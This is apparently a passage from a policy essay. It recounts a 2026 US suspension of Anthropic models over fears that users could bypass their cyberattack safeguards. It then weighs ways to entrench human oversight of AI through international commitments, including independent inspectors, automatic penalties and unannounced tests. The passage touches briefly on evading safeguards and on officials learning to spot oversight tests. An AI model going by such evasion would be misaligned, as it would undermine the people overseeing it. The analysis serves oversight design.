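On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic then disabled both models for all its customers, but its other models stayed available. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the department eased some of the restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. Anthropic planned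 to restore access from 1 July, so most users had no access for almost three weeks.

Washington issued the order because American officials worried that users could get around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks, not because of anything a foreign government had done. Anthropic pledged to address security risks and to work with the US government on standards for future models, and in return the government lifted the restrictions. Foreign customers lost access as a side effect of Washington using its power over an American company.

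Even so, the episode matters for external anchors. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) describes it as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first known use of American export controls on a specific frontier model. It showed that Washington can interrupt the whole world's access to a model within hours, but also that doing so hurts American customers, which makes the threat less believable when the stakes are small.

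The same power could be used against safeguards. A government that relies on American models might drop an oversight rule because the US government objects to it on behalf of American companies. This is plausible because the United States already seeks promises about source code in its trade agreements. Europe has responded by looking for ways to depend less on American technology. If it succeeds, it will be freer to either keep or abandon its safeguards.

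### How to design an anchor for AI safeguards

A country that wanted to anchor a human oversight rule could learn four things from the earlier cases. Acting on any of them has drawbacks, which a government might reasonably decide are too great.

One way to protect an AI safeguard is to have a domestic body with its own staff and powers defend it. Latvia's anti-corruption bureau lasted better than Hungary's broad anti-corruption law. An AI oversight body should be able to inspect ministries, suspend a system and go to court without a minister's permission. The international commitment could then protect the body's budget and independence, which outsiders can check more easily than the quality of thousands of decisions. But people who understand advanced AI command high salaries, and the companies they inspect may hire them away. Voters also cannot remove the body's leaders, so a captured or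 overcautious body could block useful systems for years, as Poland's Constitutional Tribunal blocked the repair of the courts.

Penalties should not require unanimity, which let Hungary and Poland protect each other from Article 7. But majority voting still leaves room for bargaining, as the release of Hungary's money during the Ukraine talks suggests. Penalties could instead start automatically when inspectors report a breach and stop only if a majority votes to stop them. Patell and Guest discuss a related idea for American promises to rivals, in which a state puts assets in escrow and gets them back only if it keeps its word. Either method would keep p high even after other governments lose their enthusiasm. Both would also punish a country after a mistaken report unless its partners intervened, and governments that foresee this may refuse to sign.

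The commitment should also allow inspectors to check how the safeguards work in practice, by visiting unannounced and planting errors to test whether officials catch them. This is the only real defence against compliance that exists just on paper, but it is intrusive because inspectors would see people's medical and financial records and the commercial secrets of the companies that built the systems. Governments are unlikely to admit inspectors to military or intelligence services, where AI autonomy may be most dangerous. Officials who know that some cases are tests may also learn to recognise them.

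Finally, the parties should revise the rule on a fixed schedule. A requirement that makes sense for the systems of 2026 may be useless or harmful by 2036. Law's warning about overcommitment applies especially to a technology that changes this quickly. The commitment could permanently protect the principle that people must be able to understand, override and stop a system, while leaving the detailed procedures open to review every three or four years.

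Much depends on what happens to the old procedures if the parties cannot agree at a review. If the procedures lapse, a single government can end them by blocking a decision, and the safeguard could disappear, as the EU's special safeguard clauses for Bulgaria and Romania did after three years. If they continue, a country may have to keep a pointless approval step because one partner refuses to update it. Continuing them still seems the better choice for a safeguard that would be hard to restore. Either way, every review gives companies a date by which to prepare their lobbying, while the people the rule protects may not know about the review.
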